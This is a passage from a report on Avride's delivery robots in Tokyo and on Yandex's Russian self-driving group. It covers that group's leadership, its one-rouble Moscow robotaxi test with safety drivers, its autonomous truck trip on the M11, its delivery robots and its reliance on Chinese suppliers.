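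In Japan, Avride works with Rakuten, which had run robot delivery trials since 2019. Their Tokyo service opened in February 2025 with ten robots, after what EVMagz calls an extensive certification process. The robots deliver from restaurants, a Starbucks branch and several supermarkets, according to IET.

Avride was already making commercial deliveries in Seoul at that point. By May 2026, however, Distill Intelligence listed the robots in eight US cities and Tokyo, but not Seoul. The Seoul deliveries may have ended, or the list may have left them out.

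Koetsier writes in his summary of the November interview that the robots are "operating in 30+ markets" but does not define a market. The figure probably counts smaller areas, such as university campuses and delivery zones within a city, or counts a city once for each partner, because 30 different cities would mean that Avride had more than tripled its reach in about five months.

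## The self-driving group that stayed with Yandex in Russia

By November 2026, people in two Moscow districts, Maryino and Lyublino, could order a Yandex robotaxi. Each ride cost one rouble, about one US cent, and every car had a safety driver at the wheel. The Russian team also develops self-driving trucks and, as Yandex SDG did, delivery robots.

### Who leads the team

No single successor to Dmitry Polishchuk is known. Yandex credits the technology to its "autonomous transport and robots" team, but did not name the team's head when it announced a truck's trip to St Petersburg, reported in Agentstvo Moskva's *Роботрак «Яндекса» впервые в РФ проехал трассу М11 «Нева» полностью автономно*.

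Two senior figures speak publicly for the self-driving group, but neither has a title that makes him its head. Alexander Anikin runs Yandex Taxi, whose app offers the robotaxis. Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former head of Yandex in Russia, advises the chief executive. Either may have more influence over the engineers than his title suggests, but their public statements are not evidence that either man runs the group.

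*Aleksei Leshchankin @Alozarian*, an undated profile on the Russian technology site Habr, lists Leshchankin as vice-president for product at "Yandex Autonomous Technologies", which covers cars, trucks, delivery robots and humanoid robots. A head of product usually reports to whoever runs the whole business, so this doesn't identify Polishchuk's successor either.

Company registers don't show who leads the group either. Every Russian company has a registered director, but the legal entity that carried the self-driving name, Yandex Bespilotnye Tekhnologii ("Yandex Driverless Technologies"), has apparently closed. It dates from February 2020, and OpenSanctions, a database that draws on Russian tax records, lists Yandex.Taxi as its predecessor. *Contacts, activities, address, websites, branches* (2026), a compilation of register data, lists it as liquidated. Since the team is still working, Yandex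 probably moved the business into another of its companies.

According to the same compilation, the company's latest accounts show revenue of 584 million roubles and operating costs of 6.7 billion. Its loss before tax was also about 6.7 billion roubles, or roughly $80 million at the August 2026 exchange rate. The compilation doesn't specify which year the accounts cover.

Leshchankin reports securing $500 million for a five-year programme on self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. An average of $100 million a year is plausible compared with the earlier loss, but the $500 million is Leshchankin's own figure.

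### Yandex Robotics

Yandex Robotics, a company that develops robots for warehouses and other businesses, is separate from the self-driving team. It had three chief executives in 2026, who are easy to mistake for heads of the self-driving team because of the company's name.

Its first chief executive, Ivan Kalinov, had led Yandex's robotics division since 2021 and grown it from a few specialists to more than 200 engineers, according to a conference biography, Startup Village's *Ivan Kalinov*. Polishchuk was running Yandex SDG in 2021, so the two teams already had different leaders three years before the split.

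Yandex Robotics became a company in September 2024, two months after the split. Two other Yandex companies own it, Technoyak with 99% and Market Operations with 1%, according to Interfax's *Yandex Robotics changes its CEO* (2026).

Kalinov left for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to run its autonomous solutions department. Dmitry Ryabov replaced him in April 2026. Ryabov had been at Yandex for more than six years and had managed the robotics company's operations. Yandex said at the time that all key projects were continuing as usual.

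Ryabov held the post for about four months. On 21 August, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс Роботикс» вновь сменил гендиректора* (2026) reported that Georgy Klushin, the director of sales and development, had taken over. Klushin's appointment may mean that Yandex Robotics now wants to focus on finding customers, but the appointment alone is weak evidence of a new strategy.

The division of work between Yandex Robotics and the self-driving team isn't completely clear. Leshchankin mentions humanoid robots, which suggests that the self-driving team works on more than vehicles. Sberbank has competed with both for staff. Kalinov moved there from Yandex, and Leshchankin lists earlier work at SberAutoTech, the bank's self-driving company, where the test fleet grew from zero to 180 vehicles.

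### The Moscow robotaxi

The current service follows a 2023 trial in Yasenevo, in south-west Moscow, which provided about 1,700 rides in three months. Yandex began carrying its own employees in late 2025.

In July 2026, Yandex added a route for employees between its headquarters, in the Krasnaya Roza business quarter, and two offices in the Moscow-City towers, where more than 4,500 people work. Several robotaxis serve the route, according to Agentstvo Moskva's *«Яндекс» запустил роботакси между своими офисами в Москве*. Yandex described the route as an extra test before a commercial launch in Moscow by the end of the year. A fixed route lets engineers test the software on the same streets every day, but not on the varied trips that ordinary passengers request.

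To use the service in Maryino and Lyublino, a passenger chooses a route inside the test zone and selects "Robotaxi" under the Comfort or Comfort+ fare in the Yandex Go app. Up to three people can ride, and all must be over 18, according to Prime's *В Москве появилась возможность заказать роботакси через приложение "Яндекс Go"* (2026). The car uses the same kinds of sensor as Avride's, and its software accounts for the weather when calculating a path. Yandex tests the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and trains it for rain and snow.

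Yandex had opened its self-driving rides to the public by December 2026 but had not yet launched the service commercially. It called the rides a test and charged one rouble, which covers almost none of the cost.

Passengers had taken more than 1,000 rides by 19 November. They gave the rides an average rating of 4.88 out of 5, and a typical ride lasted 11.5 minutes, according to Sergeeva in *Роботакси Яндекса выполнили более тысячи поездок в Москве*. Like Avride's ratings, this average comes only from people who chose a self-driving car, and the near-free fare may also have raised their ratings.

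A thousand rides of that length add up to about 190 hours, roughly what one full-time taxi driver works in a month. That is enough to find problems with ordering and pick-ups, but far too little to measure how often the cars would have a serious crash. It was unclear whether the new service had provided more rides than the Yasenevo trial three years earlier, which provided about 1,700.

### Where the cars may drive

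Yandex can't freely extend the service across Moscow because its tests take place under a Russian experimental legal regime, which permits self-driving vehicles in named areas under set conditions. The Moscow areas include Khamovniki, Presnensky, Gagarinsky, Akademichesky, Lomonosovsky, Ramenki, Yasenevo, Maryino and Lyublino, according to Kozlova (2026) in *Яндекс вывел на улицы Москвы новое поколение роботакси*. CNews reported in *«Яндекс» выпустил на улицы Москвы новое беспилотное такси* (2026) that Yandex keeps its tests strictly within those boundaries.

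The legal limits help explain the choice of routes. The employee route runs between Krasnaya Roza in Khamovniki and Moscow-City in Presnensky, both permitted districts. Maryino and Lyublino are next to each other in the south-east of the city, so Yandex can offer trips between them as a single zone.

Permission to test in a district doesn't mean that residents can order a ride there. Yandex published a video of a car driving through four districts, Ochakovo-Matveyevskoye, Khamovniki, Yasenevo and Maryino, on a route with complicated interchanges. Cherkesova's headline, *Яндекс запустил роботакси по районам Москвы в тестовом режиме*, described a robotaxi launch across the districts, but the video showed the company training its system. Of the four, only Maryino was in the public test zone in November.

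The law is also why the cars have a safety driver, whom Yandex calls a "test driver". Yandex Taxi told the news agency RIA Novosti that current legislation requires one, according to Prime. In a similar statement published in Agentstvo Moskva's *Более тысячи поездок на роботакси совершено в Москве с момента запуска*, it added that the driver was an extra safety measure.

If the cars still need a person to prevent mistakes, a change in the law alone would not be enough for Yandex to begin driverless operation. Yandex could help outsiders judge whether the cars still need one by publishing how far they drive between safety-driver takeovers and why the takeovers happen.

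### The plan for 200 cars

Yandex planned to have 200 robotaxis on Moscow's streets by the end of 2026. Half would take passengers' orders through Yandex Go, and the other half would collect road data to improve the technology.

Yandex Taxi did not give a fleet size in its November statements. If 100 cars had been taking orders, 1,000 rides would have averaged only ten per car since the launch, so the passenger fleet was probably much smaller, unless most of the cars had only just started work.

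Yandex still uses the Hyundai Sonatas from before the split. In July 2026 it began road tests of a second model, the Kaiyi X7, a Chinese crossover that it intends to use alongside them. It presented the X7 robotaxi again on 3 December, and Savikhina, in *Яндекс показал роботакси нового поколения на базе китайской Kaiyi X7*, reported that the cars would join the Moscow fleet before the end of the year, so the passengers in November had presumably been riding in Sonatas.

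Earlier expectations are a reason for caution about the timetable. When Yandex started its Innopolis service in 2018, it planned to remove the safety driver later, but eight years on, its public service in Moscow still has one. In 2020, Polishchuk hoped the cars would drive safely through Moscow's rush hour within three to five years. The employee route now takes them through central Moscow, but Yandex did not describe their rush-hour performance in its announcement.

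The 2026 target of 200 cars is easier to check than those promises because it is a number, but it doesn't measure how well the cars drive. Yandex could put all 200 on the road and still need a person in each one. That would raise its costs and bring driverless service closer only through the data the cars collected.

### Trucks

Yandex's self-driving trucks have carried freight for Magnit, a Russian supermarket chain, since May 2025. Motorway freight is in some ways easier than a taxi service, because the trucks meet few pedestrians and can repeat the same long routes. But a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and can do more damage in a crash.

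In June 2026 a Yandex truck with a trailer drove about 700 km from Moscow to St Petersburg on the M11 motorway. A safety driver sat in the driver's seat, but Yandex said that the software drove all the way without human intervention and that this was the first such trip on that road. The truck overtook slower vehicles, steered around roadworks and passed through toll points.

The trip shows that the system can handle a complete intercity route, but not how reliably it can do so. A truck that needed human help at random moments, once every 700 km on average, would still have about a 37% chance of completing a 700 km trip without help. In its announcement, Yandex did not say how many earlier attempts there were, so the successful trip could have followed several that needed a driver's help.

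The truck made one stop, a planned break that the rules required for the safety driver. Much of the commercial appeal of driverless trucks is that they could keep going when a human driver would have to rest. With a safety driver on board, Yandex still has to pay that person and schedule breaks.

### Delivery robots

Yandex's delivery robots began commercial work in Skolkovo in 2020. According to Leshchankin's profile, the business has made more than 400,000 robot deliveries, driven 32 million kilometres autonomously and has over 250 vehicles in three countries.

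These totals are hard to compare with the more than 200,000 deliveries and 22 million kilometres that Nebius cited for Avride in 2024. Both sets of figures probably include years before the split, so adding them would count many trips twice. The mention of three countries also suggests that Leshchankin included work from before the split, when Yandex SDG had vehicles in Russia, Israel and the United States.

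Leshchankin's total of 400,000 deliveries, even if correct, doesn't show how busy the robots are now. Working that out would require the number of robots in service and their deliveries over a recent period.

Yandex appears to want many more robots. In an undated job advertisement, it sought a project manager to oversee the robots' "transition" to "full-scale manufacturing in China". The manager would also coordinate engineering changes, testing and after-sales service, which suggests Yandex designs the robots itself and relies on Chinese factories to build them in quantity.

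### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

The Kaiyi X7 and the planned robot production suggest that China is the group's main industrial partner. Yandex has also advertised for a self-driving project manager living in Chengdu, China, and for a supply-chain manager who speaks Chinese and can work with outside manufacturers.

Western export controls introduced after the invasion of Ukraine are probably only part of the reason Yandex buys from China. China is a major producer of cars, sensors and electronics, and companies unaffected by sanctions buy from it too. But Yandex has fewer alternatives than those companies if a Chinese supplier raises its prices or stops selling to Russia.

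Each X7 has 18 cameras, 11 lidars and four radars, according to Savikhina. A hundred cars would need 1,800 cameras and 1,100 lidars, not counting spares, as well as computers to process the data.

Yandex also has to fit and test the equipment again for each new car model. It was still testing the X7 in July, and by early December it had not yet added the model to its passenger fleet.
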